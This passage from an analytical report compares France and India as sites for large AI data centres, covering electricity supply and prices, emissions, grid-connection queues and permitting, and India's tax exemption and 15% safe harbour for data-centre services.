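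RTE published new scenarios for that later period on 2 December 2026. RTE's *Actualisation des Futurs énergétiques* (2026) combines several consumption paths with several mixes of nuclear and renewable plants, and simulates each system hour by hour in a warmer climate. It treats the scenarios as possible routes and doesn't assign them probabilities. France would need between 650 and 920 TWh of electricity a year to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, with 810 TWh in the central scenario, according to Enerdata's *RTE raises France's 2050 electricity demand outlook to 810 TWh* (2026).

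RTE's previous central figure was about 650 TWh. Kotov (2026), writing for the Russian trade site Pronedra, attributes the increase mainly to lower estimates of how much plant matter France can burn for energy and how much carbon its forests and soils can absorb. With less of both, electricity has to replace more fossil fuel. RTE also revised its assumptions about aviation, shipping and digital demand. The low scenario now depends on changed habits and greater efficiency, and the high one on a stronger industrial revival. In another scenario, France decarbonises too slowly, uses about 750 TWh and misses carbon neutrality.

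To reach even 650 TWh, France would have to generate about 100 TWh a year more than it did in 2025, and the central scenario requires over 260 TWh more than in 2025. France will also have to replace some of its reactors as they age. The first of EDF's next series of reactors should start around 2038, so wind and solar must supply most of the growth before then. In 2025 France added 5.9 GW of solar and 1.3 GW of wind capacity, which would produce about 9.5 TWh a year at that year's average rates of output. Adding the same capacity every year for 25 years would raise annual output by close to 240 TWh. That would be almost enough for the central scenario if nuclear output held steady, which would require new reactors.

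Data centres that open in France by 2030 can run on power the country already produces. Later ones will depend on power plants not yet built, as they would in India.

### What India generates, and when

Coal supplies nearly three-quarters of India's electricity. Solar and wind together supplied about 12% in the year to March 2025, hydropower 8% and nuclear 3%. But non-fossil plants made up just over half of the 500 GW of generating capacity installed by September 2025. Solar panels produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so a gigawatt of solar yields only about a quarter to a third as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of coal run steadily.

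A data centre needs power at all hours. A 1 GW site running at 85% of capacity on only solar power and batteries would need 20.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. If the panels can feed it directly for eight hours, they cover 6.8 GWh, and the batteries must deliver the other 13.6 GWh. Batteries lose roughly 12% of the energy that passes through them, so they need about 15.5 GWh of charge, which brings the panels' total daily output to about 22 GWh. At an average output of 25% of their capacity, a good figure for India, that takes about 3.7 GW of panels.

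That calculation is for an average day. During the monsoon, from June to September, solar output falls for weeks, which is longer than any affordable battery can cover. Wind is strongest in those months, particularly in the south and west, so developers combine wind with solar and keep a grid connection for the remaining hours. An Indian data centre whose operator claims it runs on renewables therefore usually relies on coal power for part of the night.

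India now holds public tenders for renewable power from solar, wind and storage built together. Under these "firm and dispatchable" or "round-the-clock" contracts, the developer promises to deliver a set share of the buyer's needs, in some cases during specified hours. Bids in the tenders of 2023 to 2025 mostly fell between 4.4 and 5.1 rupees per kilowatt-hour, about twice the price of solar power alone.

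### Open access and plants built for one user

The Electricity Act of 2003 opened the Indian market to these arrangements. It lets companies build thermal, solar or wind plants without a generating licence. It also gives large users "open access", the right to buy from a producer of their choice if they pay to use the grid. The original threshold was 1 MW of demand, which any commercial data centre exceeds. Rules issued in 2022 lowered it to 100 kW for renewable power.

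A data centre using open access signs a contract with a generator, which may be in another state, and obtains the grid operator's agreement to carry the power. The data centre and the generator schedule deliveries in fifteen-minute blocks and pay penalties if they depart from the schedule. These rules make it harder to rely on a single wind or solar farm, whose output changes with the weather.

The main obstacle to buying power from another supplier in India is the "cross-subsidy surcharge". State electricity companies charge businesses more than it costs to serve them and use the difference to keep prices low for farmers and poorer households. When a large customer leaves, the state company loses that income, so the law lets it collect the surcharge on the power the customer buys elsewhere. This often adds 1 to 2 rupees per kilowatt-hour, and some states add a further charge for power plants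 left idle when the customer leaves.

Companies can avoid the cross-subsidy surcharge by owning part of the plant. If the users hold at least 26% of the equity and consume at least 51% of the yearly output, the plant legally counts as "captive". A hyperscaler can meet this test easily, but a colocation company may find it harder because it has to invest in a power plant before it knows how much electricity its tenants will use.

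The largest projects pair a data centre with new electricity supply. When Google announced its site at Visakhapatnam in October 2025, it and Adani said they would jointly invest in transmission lines, clean power plants and energy storage in the surrounding state, Andhra Pradesh. Adani builds power plants, transmission lines and data centres, so one group can coordinate all three. No company in France is comparable to Adani in this respect, but EDF comes closest because it has old power station sites.

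### What private nuclear power could add

In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which ended the state's monopoly on running nuclear plants and allowed private companies to apply for licences to build, own and operate reactors. The law also removed a rule that had deterred foreign manufacturers for fifteen years by exposing equipment suppliers to large claims after an accident. Nuclear power would give data centres constant low-carbon electricity without batteries.

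India's nuclear reactors have a capacity of 8.8 GW and generated about 57 TWh in the year to March 2025, less than a sixth of French nuclear output. The government aims to reach 100 GW by 2047, which would generate more than 700 TWh a year, nearly double France's current nuclear output. To get there, India would have to add more than 4 GW of reactors every year for two decades, and it has never come close to that pace.

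The quickest nuclear option for private users is probably the 220 MW reactor that India's state nuclear company has built many times. At the end of 2024, the company invited industrial firms to finance such reactors for their own use. A 1 GW data centre running at 85% would need four or five of them. India's newer 700 MW reactors, at Kakrapar and in Rajasthan, each took about thirteen years to build. The smaller, more familiar design should be faster, but private nuclear power is unlikely to reach an Indian data centre before the early 2030s and won't matter much to the sites companies have pledged so far.

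### Prices before any relief

The comparison below converts Indian prices at 105 rupees to the euro and excludes electricity taxes and the relief that each government offers. The figures for delivery to the site are estimates. They include grid charges of up to €10 per MWh in France, where a very large site connected at the highest voltage may pay only €3, and about 1 rupee per kilowatt-hour for transmission and losses in India.

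| Source of power | Price at the plant or on the market, per MWh | Delivered to a large site, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| France, year-ahead market at the end of 2025 | €51 | €54–61 |
| France, next-day market, 2025 average | €61 | €64–71 |
| France, long-term nuclear contract at full cost | about €60 | €63–70 |
| India, firm renewables from the user's own plant | €42–49 | €51–58 |
| India, firm renewables bought from another company | €42–49 | €61–77 |
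| India, state electricity company's industrial tariff | included in the delivered price | €67–86 |

Electricity in France costs less than the ordinary business tariff in India, but a company that part-owns its power plant in India could pay less than it would in France. Power from new Indian coal plants costs more than firm renewables, at about 5.4 to 6.3 rupees per kilowatt-hour (€51 to €60 per MWh) before transmission in recent tenders. The Indian prices for firm renewables slightly understate the buyer's full cost, because the contracts don't cover every hour and the buyer has to get the remaining power from the grid at a higher price.

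French power for next-day delivery was on average €28 per MWh cheaper than German power in 2025 and €55 cheaper than Italian power, according to CRE. But French power was more expensive than German power in every year from 2012 to 2023, by €40 per MWh in 2022. An investor who signs only short contracts is assuming that the conditions of 2024 and 2025, including good reactor performance and weak demand, will continue, even though data centres will push demand up.

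A difference of €10 per MWh matters little for an AI data centre. A 1 GW site running at 85% of capacity uses about 7.4 TWh a year, so the difference comes to about €74 million a year, less than 2% of the yearly cost of its servers on Epoch AI's estimates. It matters more to a colocation company, which competes on the price of space and power, and much more to the French factories that would buy from the same market.

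### Carbon and reliability

France has a much clearer advantage on carbon. Its electricity emits about 20 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, because fossil fuels produced only 18.7 of the 547.5 TWh generated in 2025. The Indian average is around 720 grams. Running 5 GW of data centres on average French power would emit about 0.7 million tonnes a year, compared with 27 million tonnes on average Indian power.

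A data centre in India that got 70% of its electricity from its own wind, solar and storage, and the rest from the grid, would cause about 216 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. That is less than a third of the national average but still ten times the French figure. A company with a strict climate target could meet it much more easily in France, where it would not need to build its own power supply.

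The French figure does not include the effect on emissions elsewhere in Europe. Pauline Denis, the Shift Project note's main author, points out that French electricity exports earn money and reduce emissions abroad when they replace fossil power. If 37 TWh of exports would otherwise have replaced gas-fired power emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, using that electricity in French data centres would add about 15 million tonnes of emissions in neighbouring countries. Some of the exports replace cleaner power, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still likely to be many times the 0.7 million tonnes that the data centres' operators would report.

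Companies could also avoid a slow or crowded grid by burning gas on site, as some do in the United States. No French data centre runs directly on gas, and no one has announced plans for one that would, though several sites in Ireland had contracts for gas connections by 2025.

France's electricity supply is also more reliable, but the averages exaggerate the difference for a large data centre. India reported a national energy shortage of 0.1% in the year to March 2025. Its towns and cities had power for an average of 23.4 hours a day, and most of the cuts came from faults and maintenance on local lines. A large data centre connects to the high-voltage network, where cuts are much rarer. It would need backup generators in either country, so the extra cost in India is mainly for fuel and wear. The equipment that keeps servers running while the generators start would also have to meet stricter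 requirements there.

In India, electricity demand is highest on the hottest days and often peaks again in the evening, after solar output has gone. A data centre's cooling also needs more power than usual at these times. In France, heatwaves can force reactors on warm rivers to reduce output, but demand is low at that time of year.

### Does France win on energy?

France can supply data centres that open before 2030 with several gigawatts of low-carbon power at nearly every hour of the year, without waiting for new plants and at a price close to India's. Few countries can make that offer. France can do so because it has surplus power from reactors built mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Each gigawatt of data centres it connects reduces the surplus available to later projects.

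India has no reserve comparable to France's, but it is expanding its supply much faster. In the year to March 2025 it added about 24 GW of solar and 4 GW of wind capacity, enough to produce around 45 TWh a year. That is nearly five times what France's 2025 additions would produce. India has built even faster since then, and government planners expect it to add close to 100 GW of coal capacity by 2035. If AI companies want tens of gigawatts outside the United States and China in the 2030s, India has a better chance than France of building the power plants.

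Other users in India need the new electricity too. Consumption rose by 70 TWh, but new solar and wind farms supplied only 45 TWh, and coal had to supply part of the increase. In Rajasthan, which has some of the country's best solar sites, developers have had to cut midday output because the grid couldn't carry it. If hyperscalers only buy electricity from the grid, their data centres add to this strain and will probably keep coal plants running longer. Paying for new wind, solar and storage would expand the supply.

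India's prospects also depend more on batteries than France's do, because India has far more sunshine and much more demand still to meet. Battery costs fell steeply in the Indian tenders of 2024 and 2025, and further falls would make stored solar power at night cheaper than power from new coal plants in more of the country. France could benefit from cheap batteries too, since it had 513 hours of negative wholesale prices in 2025, when producers paid others to take their power.

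## How long does it take to obtain a site, a permit and a grid connection?

France has surplus electricity, but new sites often wait years for a grid connection. The Shift Project points out that a yearly surplus does not guarantee connection capacity in every area. *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (Sia Partners, 2026) cites Amazon as saying that a connection can take up to seven years, notably in Europe, while a data centre takes about two years to build. An accelerated procedure cuts the wait to three or four years at a small number of French sites, not much longer than a large project should expect in India.

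| Step | France: who decides | France: usual time | India: who decides | India: usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | the landowner, often on a site the state has selected | up to a year on an accelerated site | the state government and its land agency | months on public land, years on private land |
| Public consultation | the developer, with independent guarantors | up to six months, including the report and reply | not required for building projects | none |
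| Permits | the mayor and the prefect, or the prefect alone | about two years | state environmental and pollution authorities | up to 105 days for environmental clearance, after the impact study |
| Grid connection | RTE | seven to ten years, or three to four if accelerated | the state or national transmission company | about two to three years |

The steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. The grid connection time for India is an estimate for a site near a strong part of the grid.

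### Land the French state has already chosen

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French government offered investors a list of 35 sites suitable for data centres. With the list, developers do not have to search for a large plot near a strong power line, and the state can steer projects away from crowded parts of the grid.

A site must meet three conditions to qualify for the accelerated connection, according to CRE's *Délibération n°2025-120* (2025), the regulator's decision approving the procedure. The site must offer several dozen hectares, lie close to the 400-kilovolt network and be in an area where the grid can supply a lot of power quickly and without restrictions. RTE checks the grid, and the body that manages the land confirms that it is available, before the state selects the site.

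The land manager, which may be a local authority or a port, picks the developer and doesn't have to hold a competition. At Escaudain, the local authority had begun exclusive negotiations with Data4 by the end of 2025, and Data4 has since confirmed the project, Telecompaper reports.

EDF separately offers its own land. In February 2025 it identified four of its industrial sites, with about 2 GW of grid capacity between them, and invited developers to apply. Former power stations suit data centres because heavy power lines already run to them. Montereau and Bouchain both came out of this programme. EDF is now setting up a unit to make use of its spare land, mainly by converting old thermal sites for data centres, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026). This supply of sites will run out because EDF has a limited number of old power stations.

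According to Fleury, Hainsdorf and Berg's *Data Centers and French Sovereignty* (2026), a foreign developer that creates a new company and builds from scratch does not currently need approval under France's foreign investment rules, but one that buys a French company may. If approval is needed, the economy ministry has 30 working days for a first review and 45 more if it wants to impose conditions. The lawyers warn that it is hard to distinguish a new project from an existing one, which matters to funds that buy half-developed sites.

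### The ordinary route to the grid

A developer can start by asking RTE for an exploratory study, which takes six weeks and does not bind RTE. The developer then requests a technical and financial proposal, which RTE must deliver within three months. This proposal binds RTE and describes the connection, its cost and its date. These time limits come from CRE's *Délibération n°2025-193* (2025). If RTE is studying a shared connection for several users in the same area, it can suspend new requests for up to eight months.

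The developer joins the queue when it accepts the proposal. It doesn't need a building permit at that point, but it must show RTE its permits at least three months before RTE is due to send the connection agreement. RTE then completes the works and switches on the supply.

The studies and offers take less than five months if nothing interrupts them. Most of the remaining time goes on strengthening the grid, since new lines and substations need their own permits and equipment. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide for investors, *Securing Network Access*, advises planning for seven to ten years in total.

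A developer that doesn't need all its power at once can ask for a connection that grows in four steps over ten years. The first step must provide at least 10% but less than half of the final power, and the supply must reach at least 40% by the fifth year. A 1 GW campus could therefore begin with 100 MW. This suits a developer that is still looking for tenants, and it gives RTE a more realistic idea of when the developer will need the rest.

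### The accelerated connection

The accelerated procedure, which CRE approved in May 2025 and the industry calls the "fast track", reverses part of this order. RTE reserves grid capacity for a site before a developer is chosen. The reservation lasts nine months, and RTE can extend it by up to three if the selection is still under way.

The chosen developer signs a connection commitment, pays 30% of the cost and provides a bank guarantee worth 10% of the cost of extending the grid to the site. It then has at most 16 months to obtain a building permit. Once it has the permit, it pays another 60% and signs the connection agreement. It pays the balance when the connection is ready. If the permit doesn't arrive in time, RTE can end the project and release the capacity, unless the state asks it to hold the capacity for another developer. CRE accepted the 16-month limit but told RTE to provide for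 diligent developers whose permits are late through no fault of their own.

RTE saves time in two ways. It orders studies, equipment and works before the developer has its permits, which is why it asks for so much money early. It also supplies full power before it has strengthened the wider grid, and makes up for the missing capacity by changing how it runs the system. That can be expensive, so the developer pays an extra charge for early access. CRE's decision defines the fast track by voltage and sets no minimum size, although Slaughter and May describe it as open to projects above 400 MW.

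RTE may first have to connect a site temporarily by tapping an existing line. French rules generally limited such taps to 120 MW and banned them on the 400-kilovolt network. The government drafted an exception allowing up to 240 MW for three years, or five in some cases, and the regulator, CRE, supported it in *Délibération n°2026-55* (2026). CRE also warned that these connections increase the risk of power cuts and make maintenance harder to plan. For a campus that fills up gradually, starting a year or two sooner probably justifies those drawbacks.

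The fast track will make some nearby projects wait longer. Those that have already accepted an offer keep their rights, but those still waiting for one will get a proposal that allows for the power reserved for the state's chosen site.

### What the status of major national interest shortens

A large data centre in France needs a building permit, normally from the mayor. Because of its backup generators, it usually also needs an environmental authorisation from the prefect, the state's representative in each department. The prefect decides after an environmental assessment and a public inquiry.

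Microsoft's €2 billion site in Alsace has taken this ordinary route. The company unveiled the project in mid-2024, and the public inquiry has since given it a favourable opinion, but the prefect must still examine it, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft makes progress with EUR 2 bln data centre project in Alsace*.

Designation as a "project of major national interest" speeds up some of these steps. A green industry law created this status in October 2023, mainly for factories, and the law simplifying economic life extended it to data centres. The Assemblée nationale adopted the final *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* on 14 April 2026, and the Sénat followed the next day. On 21 May, the Constitutional Council struck out 23 of the 84 articles entirely and two in part, according to CNGTC, the national council of commercial court clerks. The data centre provisions, in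 article 35, survived. The law is dated 26 May and appeared in the official journal on 27 May, according to *Centres de données (data centers)* (Gossement, 2026). It came into force on 28 May, two days before SoftBank announced its pledge.

The government grants the status by decree, project by project. The state can then adapt local planning documents to the project, and it issues the building permit in place of the mayor. The energy minister can ask RTE to reserve enough grid capacity, and RTE can use faster procedures for the lines and substations the project needs. Business France's *France simplifies its business environment to accelerate investment projects* advertises the status to foreign companies on that basis.

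Data centres get less from the status than factories do. A project that would harm protected species needs an exemption, and one condition is an "overriding reason of major public interest". For a factory, the government can recognise that reason early, when it grants the status, which removes one objection that opponents could later raise in court. Fleury and colleagues, writing before the final vote, expected data centres to have the same advantage. The final law rules this out, according to the environment ministry's guide, *Loi n°2026-403 du 26 mai 2026 de simplification de la vie économique*. Article 36 allows early recognition for other projects that the state formally declares to be in the general interest, so a data centre may be able to get it that way.

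Projects with the status also need a further government decree before they can exceed local height limits. The law allows the authorities to refuse a building permit to a data centre in an area short of water.

Delfineo's *French simplification law* (2026) relays an industry estimate that major sites take five to seven years to deliver in France, compared with a target of about ten months once a project has the status. Those two figures can't measure the same thing, because nobody builds and connects a large data centre in ten months. The target is more plausible for the building permit alone, which Delfineo says ordinarily takes about two years. If so, the status could save a little over a year on permits. It would save far more if the minister also got RTE to reserve grid capacity, since the connection takes longest.

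### Le Bosquel so far

SoftBank's 1 GW campus south of Amiens is among the first large projects to go through these steps since the law changed. On 17 August 2026, eleven weeks after the summit, the project company and RTE jointly asked the national commission for public debate to appoint a guarantor for a preliminary consultation. The commission appointed two, Jean-Michel Stievenard and Jean Raymond Wattiez, on 2 September (Commission nationale du débat public, *Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1*, 2026). Guarantors check that the public receives proper information and a fair hearing, but they do not rule on the project.

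The applicant was Silver Bands France Computcenter Bosquel. SoftBank's name does not appear in the decision, but its link to the applicant is fairly clear, because SoftBank bought the American chip designer Ampere through a subsidiary called Silver Bands 6. The consultation covers both the data centre and its high-voltage connection, so residents can discuss them together.

French law then requires the developer to announce the consultation at least 15 days in advance. The consultation can last from 15 days to three months. The guarantors have a month to publish their report, and the developer has two more months to say how it will respond. If a three-month consultation had opened in early October, SoftBank's reply would be due by early April 2027. The company would still need its environmental authorisation and building permit.

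Le Bosquel is probably on the fast track, given its size and target dates. If SoftBank signed its connection commitment around the time of the June summit, it has until about October 2027 to obtain a building permit. A consultation that ran to the legal limit would leave only six months between SoftBank's reply and that deadline. The company can prepare its applications in the meantime, but it would be hard to make a major change to the project in time.

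On the same assumption, RTE would complete the connection between mid-2029 and mid-2030. That fits well with the completion dates Macron gave, but not with the 2028 opening that Reuters reported for Le Bosquel, unless RTE provides a temporary connection. At the proposed limit of 240 MW, the campus would open with less than a quarter of its planned power.

### Which SoftBank project has 1.3 GW?

Eastmoney reported in a single line on 10 November that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status, without specifying the site or the kind of status. Dunkirk is the most likely site because its share of the first phase is about 1.7 GW, while Le Bosquel and Bouchain are both too small.

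The 1.7 GW figure may be the site's total power draw, and the 1.3 GW figure the power available to its computing equipment. The ratio between them would be about 1.3, which is within the normal range. SoftBank may instead have reduced the project, in which case the three sites would provide 2.7 GW, not 3.1 GW. The 1.3 GW figure could also refer to a new site from the second phase.

SoftBank's status is more likely to be that of major national interest than RTE's accelerated connection. The government grants major national interest status to a named project, whereas RTE's procedure applies to a site, usually before it has a developer. If SoftBank does have the government status, it has gained a quicker route through planning and a claim on grid capacity, but it would still need the permits.

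### How the queue reached 21 GW

The grid capacity reserved for French data centres has roughly quadrupled since the end of 2024. Projects added about 7 GW in the eleven months to October 2026, or more than 600 MW a month. That monthly increase is nearly as much as the installed power of all the data centres operating in France, which is a little over 700 MW according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Data centers en Île-de-France*.

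AtmoGreen Studio also cites a 2025 industry forecast that installed power will reach 2 to 2.3 GW by 2030. That looks low after the pledges of 2026, but even twice that amount would use only about a fifth of the reserved capacity. Breizh-Info reports that foreign companies hold most of the reservations and French companies only 9%.

The wait is longest around Paris, where cloud companies want to be close to customers and to each other. The Paris region, Île-de-France, has 44% of France's data centres and 65% to 70% of their installed power. Loupia (2026) reports on the technology site Clubic that operators in the region's most crowded areas wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than they need to obtain permits and build. The delay is due partly to physical limits and partly, according to the regional planning agency, Institut Paris Region, to "ghost projects" that occupy places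 in the queue.

Developers pay little to request a place in the grid connection queue. RTE charges a lump sum of €42,000 before tax when a developer asks for a connection proposal, according to CRE's *Délibération n°2026-32* (2026), and deducts it from the first instalment if the developer goes ahead. By comparison, a 1 GW campus costs billions of euros. UFE, the French electricity industry's association, called these early financial commitments a weak deterrent in its reply to a consultation on storage projects, such as batteries, which follow the same general RTE procedure as data centres.

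A reservation can be worth far more than it cost, because buyers will pay for a site with guaranteed power. This attracts speculators, but Sia Partners reports that some operators also reserve extra capacity for their own future growth. An operator that expects to wait seven years has to guess its needs that far ahead, and reserving too much has cost very little.

### How France could clear the queue

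RTE has already tightened its rules. Developers must submit a detailed schedule when they apply and update it every year. They must also document the power they need. If they request more than they have documented and can't explain the gap, RTE limits the connection to 125% of the documented need. A developer that asks for 500 MW but can justify only 300 MW would get 375 MW.

Since 29 June 2026, every project in the queue, including those that joined under the old rules, has had to prove that it is making progress. Reserved capacity was still close to 21 GW in October, but that is too early to judge the rule because RTE needs time to check the evidence and remove projects.

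RTE can also take back unused capacity after a site opens. It can cut the site's reservation to 25% above the highest power drawn over five years. A site that reserved 1,000 MW but never drew more than 400 MW would keep 500 MW. Slaughter and May advises developers that signed after 1 August 2025 to expect no compensation.

In early 2026 RTE proposed a bigger change, from "first come, first served" to "first ready, first served". Projects would move ahead if they had secured their land, provided financial guarantees and placed their first equipment orders. In its reply to RTE's consultation, UFE (2026) supports a change as long as the criteria are objective and transparent and the authorities oversee them. Manufacturers agree that speculation must stop. The industry federation France Industrie's *Consultation publique RTE sur la Refonte du Raccordement des clients* (2026) backs tighter rules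 on transferring connection contracts and would ban companies from selling them at a profit.

"First ready" favours companies that can pay for land and equipment before they know when they will have power. Amazon or Microsoft could do that easily, but a developer often can't, because its lenders want to see tenants and its tenants want a connection date. The rule would probably remove many ghost projects, along with some real ones that depend on outside finance. RTE also asked whether projects already past a certain milestone should be exempt. A generous exemption would protect companies that have acted in good faith, but it would leave much of the current queue in place.

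The Paris region wants to go further and rank projects by their expected contribution to the area. That would give elected officials more influence, but a project's contribution is much harder to assess than whether it has a signed land contract. The region also wants data centres to pay all their network costs. Currently, a developer pays for its own connection, while all French electricity users share the cost of strengthening the wider grid. Changing that would require a new law. As of mid-October, RTE was preparing special plans for the Paris region and had not published its final national rules.

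Parliament is considering a related charge. The *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'implantation des centres de données* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), a bill the Senate had passed by late March, would make data centres contribute to RTE's costs when RTE gives them unrestricted power early.

Another remedy is to prepare more sites away from the crowded areas. The Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages recommended more fast-track sites, more use of derelict industrial land and a lighter version of the special approval that large business premises need around Paris. Sites elsewhere would help companies that can locate anywhere, such as those training AI models, more than cloud operators whose customers need a site near Paris.

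### In India, the state government comes first

India's national government sets the rules for electricity and the environment, but an investor deals mainly with one of the 28 states. The state controls public land, runs the local grid and can offer concessions, so companies often negotiate with several states before choosing one.

Each large Indian state has an agency that holds land for industry, such as the Andhra Pradesh Industrial Infrastructure Corporation. These agencies can allot a plot within months if the government already owns the land and nobody lives on it or farms it. Private land takes much longer. If the state acquires it for a private company, a 2013 law requires a social impact study and the consent of 80% of the affected landowning families. Developers therefore prefer public land or existing industrial parks.

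In India, big projects usually go to an investment board led by the state's chief minister. The board considers land, concessions, power and water together, which no single body does in France. Smaller approvals go through a "single window", an office or website that collects applications and passes them to each department. Andhra Pradesh promises decisions within 21 working days. Telangana, whose capital is Hyderabad, allows 15 days for the largest projects and treats an application as approved if there is no decision by then. A single window speeds up the paperwork, but it doesn't provide substations or water mains, or replace the environmental review.

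India's environmental rules treat data centres as buildings. A project with more than 20,000 square metres of floor space needs clearance from a state-level authority. A project with more than 150,000 square metres, or on a site of at least 50 hectares, must also carry out an environmental impact study, which usually takes several months. The authority should then decide within 105 days. Building projects are exempt from the public hearing that a mine or power station would need, which saves months compared with France but gives residents no formal chance to question the developer. The state pollution board must also consent before construction starts and again before the site begins operating.

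In India, a data centre can connect to the state transmission company's network or, if it needs at least 50 MW, directly to the national one. The Central Transmission Utility plans the national network and handles requests to connect to it. Both routes start with a study of whether the existing lines can carry the load. If they can't, the company concerned has to plan new lines, find a builder and secure the right to cross each landowner's property. Disputes over crossing land are a common cause of delay.

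Since 2024, an Indian consumer with a load of at least 25 MW has been able to build a dedicated line to the national network without a transmission licence. A company that can pay for the line can therefore avoid waiting for a public utility to build it, although the network must still have enough spare capacity. Data centres in France may not own or operate any part of the public network, according to Slaughter and May.

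Amazon announced its existing Hyderabad cluster in November 2020 and opened it in November 2022. Two years is close to the minimum for a new AI site there, because Amazon had begun the approvals before the announcement and the cluster was at first much smaller than the campuses companies now plan.

### Google's route to Visakhapatnam

Google signed a preliminary agreement with Andhra Pradesh in December 2024. On 8 October 2025, the state's investment board, under chief minister N. Chandrababu Naidu, approved a 1 GW proposal from Raiden Infotech India, a Google subsidiary. Google announced its $15 billion plan six days later.

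In late November 2025, the state cabinet agreed to allot about 480 acres (194 hectares) at Tarluvada, Adavivaram and Rambilli, three locations around the city. At Google's request, the land went to its partner Adani. The price and the other concessions were part of the same negotiation.

Google went from a preliminary agreement to a decision on land in under a year. SoftBank moved faster at the start, making its pledge less than two months after Son first talked with Macron. But Google had the state's approval and a package of terms before it announced anything, whereas SoftBank announced first and began its public consultation afterwards. The Indian sequence gives an investor more certainty on the day of the announcement, but gives the public less opportunity to influence the plan before the government commits itself.

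After the cabinet's decision, officials still had to recover some of the land at Tarluvada from small farmers to whom the state had earlier assigned plots, and settle their compensation. A campus of this size also needs environmental clearance, pollution consents and a high-voltage supply. Dividing it among three locations means three sets of site works and connections, but each location needs only part of the gigawatt, which is easier to supply than the full load at one point.

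### Grid, land and water in the rest of India

Ashish Mittal, a consulting director at the research firm Crisil Intelligence, said in October 2026 that the three main obstacles for India's data centre industry were grid connections, suitable locations and water (Webindia123, *Grid connectivity, land and water availability key hurdles for India's data centre*). He asked state governments to provide all three faster and said the industry needed more support under existing policies, not necessarily new reforms.

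France has been rewriting its laws and queue rules because too many projects hold rights to the same grid. Mittal considers India's rules mostly adequate, but finds it difficult to get a particular state to deliver a plot, a power line and a water supply at the same time. A company of Google's size can make that happen by negotiating with the chief minister and can help pay for the infrastructure. A smaller colocation company has less influence and depends more on how well the state's agencies work together.

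Other approvals may also be of little use if a site lacks water. A plot near a strong substation is a poor site for evaporative cooling if the local reservoir runs low before the monsoon. Mittal expects newer technology to reduce both power and water needs. Developers can already choose cooling that uses little water, but it uses more electricity and so requires a larger grid connection.

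## What tax relief and subsidies does each country give?

India's main national offer to foreign cloud companies is an income tax exemption that lasts until 2047. Its states add subsidies, which could reach €2.1 billion for Google's site at Visakhapatnam. France has no tax holiday, but it charges data centres a reduced electricity tax, which saves a 1 GW site about €80 million a year. EU law would stop France from paying a subsidy on the Indian scale. Rupee conversions below again use a rate of 105 to the euro.

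### The tax risk India wanted to remove

A country can usually tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a fixed place of business or an agent that acts for it. The country can then tax the profit it attributes to that establishment. A cloud company that served German customers from servers in Mumbai therefore risked Indian tax on part of its profits from those customers. Foreign companies pay about 38% in India, including surcharges, compared with about 25% for most Indian companies.

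*Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes two Indian rulings that gave companies reason to worry. In 2007 a Delhi tax tribunal found that the travel booking company Galileo had a permanent establishment in India because it supplied and controlled computer terminals in travel agents' offices. In 2018 the Authority for Advance Rulings, which told companies how tax law would apply to them, took a similar view of MasterCard's processing devices, even though an Indian subsidiary owned them. The authority gave more weight to who controlled the devices and whether they did the company's core work. Neither case concerned a cloud data centre, but a server that runs customers' software is even closer to the core of a cloud business than a travel agent's terminal is to that of a booking company.

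*India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026), written by two lawyers for Bloomberg Government, says that placing a single server in an Indian data centre could start a tax dispute. It argues that foreign investors should value the new clarity more than the exemption itself, which seems right for a company planning decades ahead. The exemption's cost to India is hard to estimate, because many companies would have kept their servers for foreign customers elsewhere without it, and the government might never have collected the tax it is giving up.

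### How the exemption works

India's Finance Act 2026 exempts income that a foreign company earns in India "by way of procuring data centre services" there. The exemption runs from 1 April 2026 through the tax year ending on 31 March 2047. The end date is the same for everyone, so companies that build earlier get relief for longer. A site that opens in April 2030 gets 17 years, and one that opens in April 2035 gets 12.

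TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* sets out the conditions. The foreign company may not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources, and an Indian company has to run the site. All sales to users in India must go through an Indian reseller. The foreign company must also keep records and file information with the tax authorities.

A hyperscaler can meet these conditions with Indian subsidiaries. Amazon already has a suitable structure, with one Indian company running its data centres and another selling its cloud services to Indian customers. Legal60's *Indian Budget 2026-27* warns that the Act doesn't say whether owning a data centre through a subsidiary counts as owning it. Finance ministry officials have indicated that it doesn't, saying the foreign company's tax treatment would be the same whether the data centre was independent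 or a subsidiary, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026). The safe harbour also applies only to related companies, so it would make little sense if subsidiaries were ruled out.

### The 15% safe harbour

When an Indian subsidiary runs a data centre for its parent, the group sets the price the parent pays and could set it so low that almost no profit remains in India. Tax authorities therefore require the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed. No one can observe that price, so companies and tax authorities often argue about it for years.

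India's safe harbour is a profit margin that the tax authorities agree in advance to accept. For data centres it is 15% of costs, which the accounting firm EY (2026) describes as a fair amount for India to tax. The subsidiary pays the ordinary Indian tax rate on that profit.

The example below uses invented figures and assumes that all the final customers are outside India.

| | Indian subsidiary | Foreign parent |
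|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115 from the parent | 180 from customers |
| Costs | 100 | 140 (115 to the subsidiary, 25 other) |
| Profit | 15 | 40 |
| Indian tax | 3.8 | 0 |

Without the exemption, Indian officials might have attributed half of the parent's profit, or 20, to the servers in India. Taxed at 38%, that would have added 7.6, twice what the subsidiary pays. The company would have argued that the subsidiary's profit of 15 already gave India a fair share of the profit to tax. The new rules settle this dispute in the company's favour.

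India would still collect up to about $320 million (€270 million) a year in tax from a site with 1 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's estimates imply that such a site would cost about $8.4 billion a year, including servers, buildings and electricity, and a 15% margin on that gives a taxable profit of $1.26 billion. The tax figure is an upper estimate because Epoch AI's costs include a return for shareholders, which is not a cost in tax accounts.

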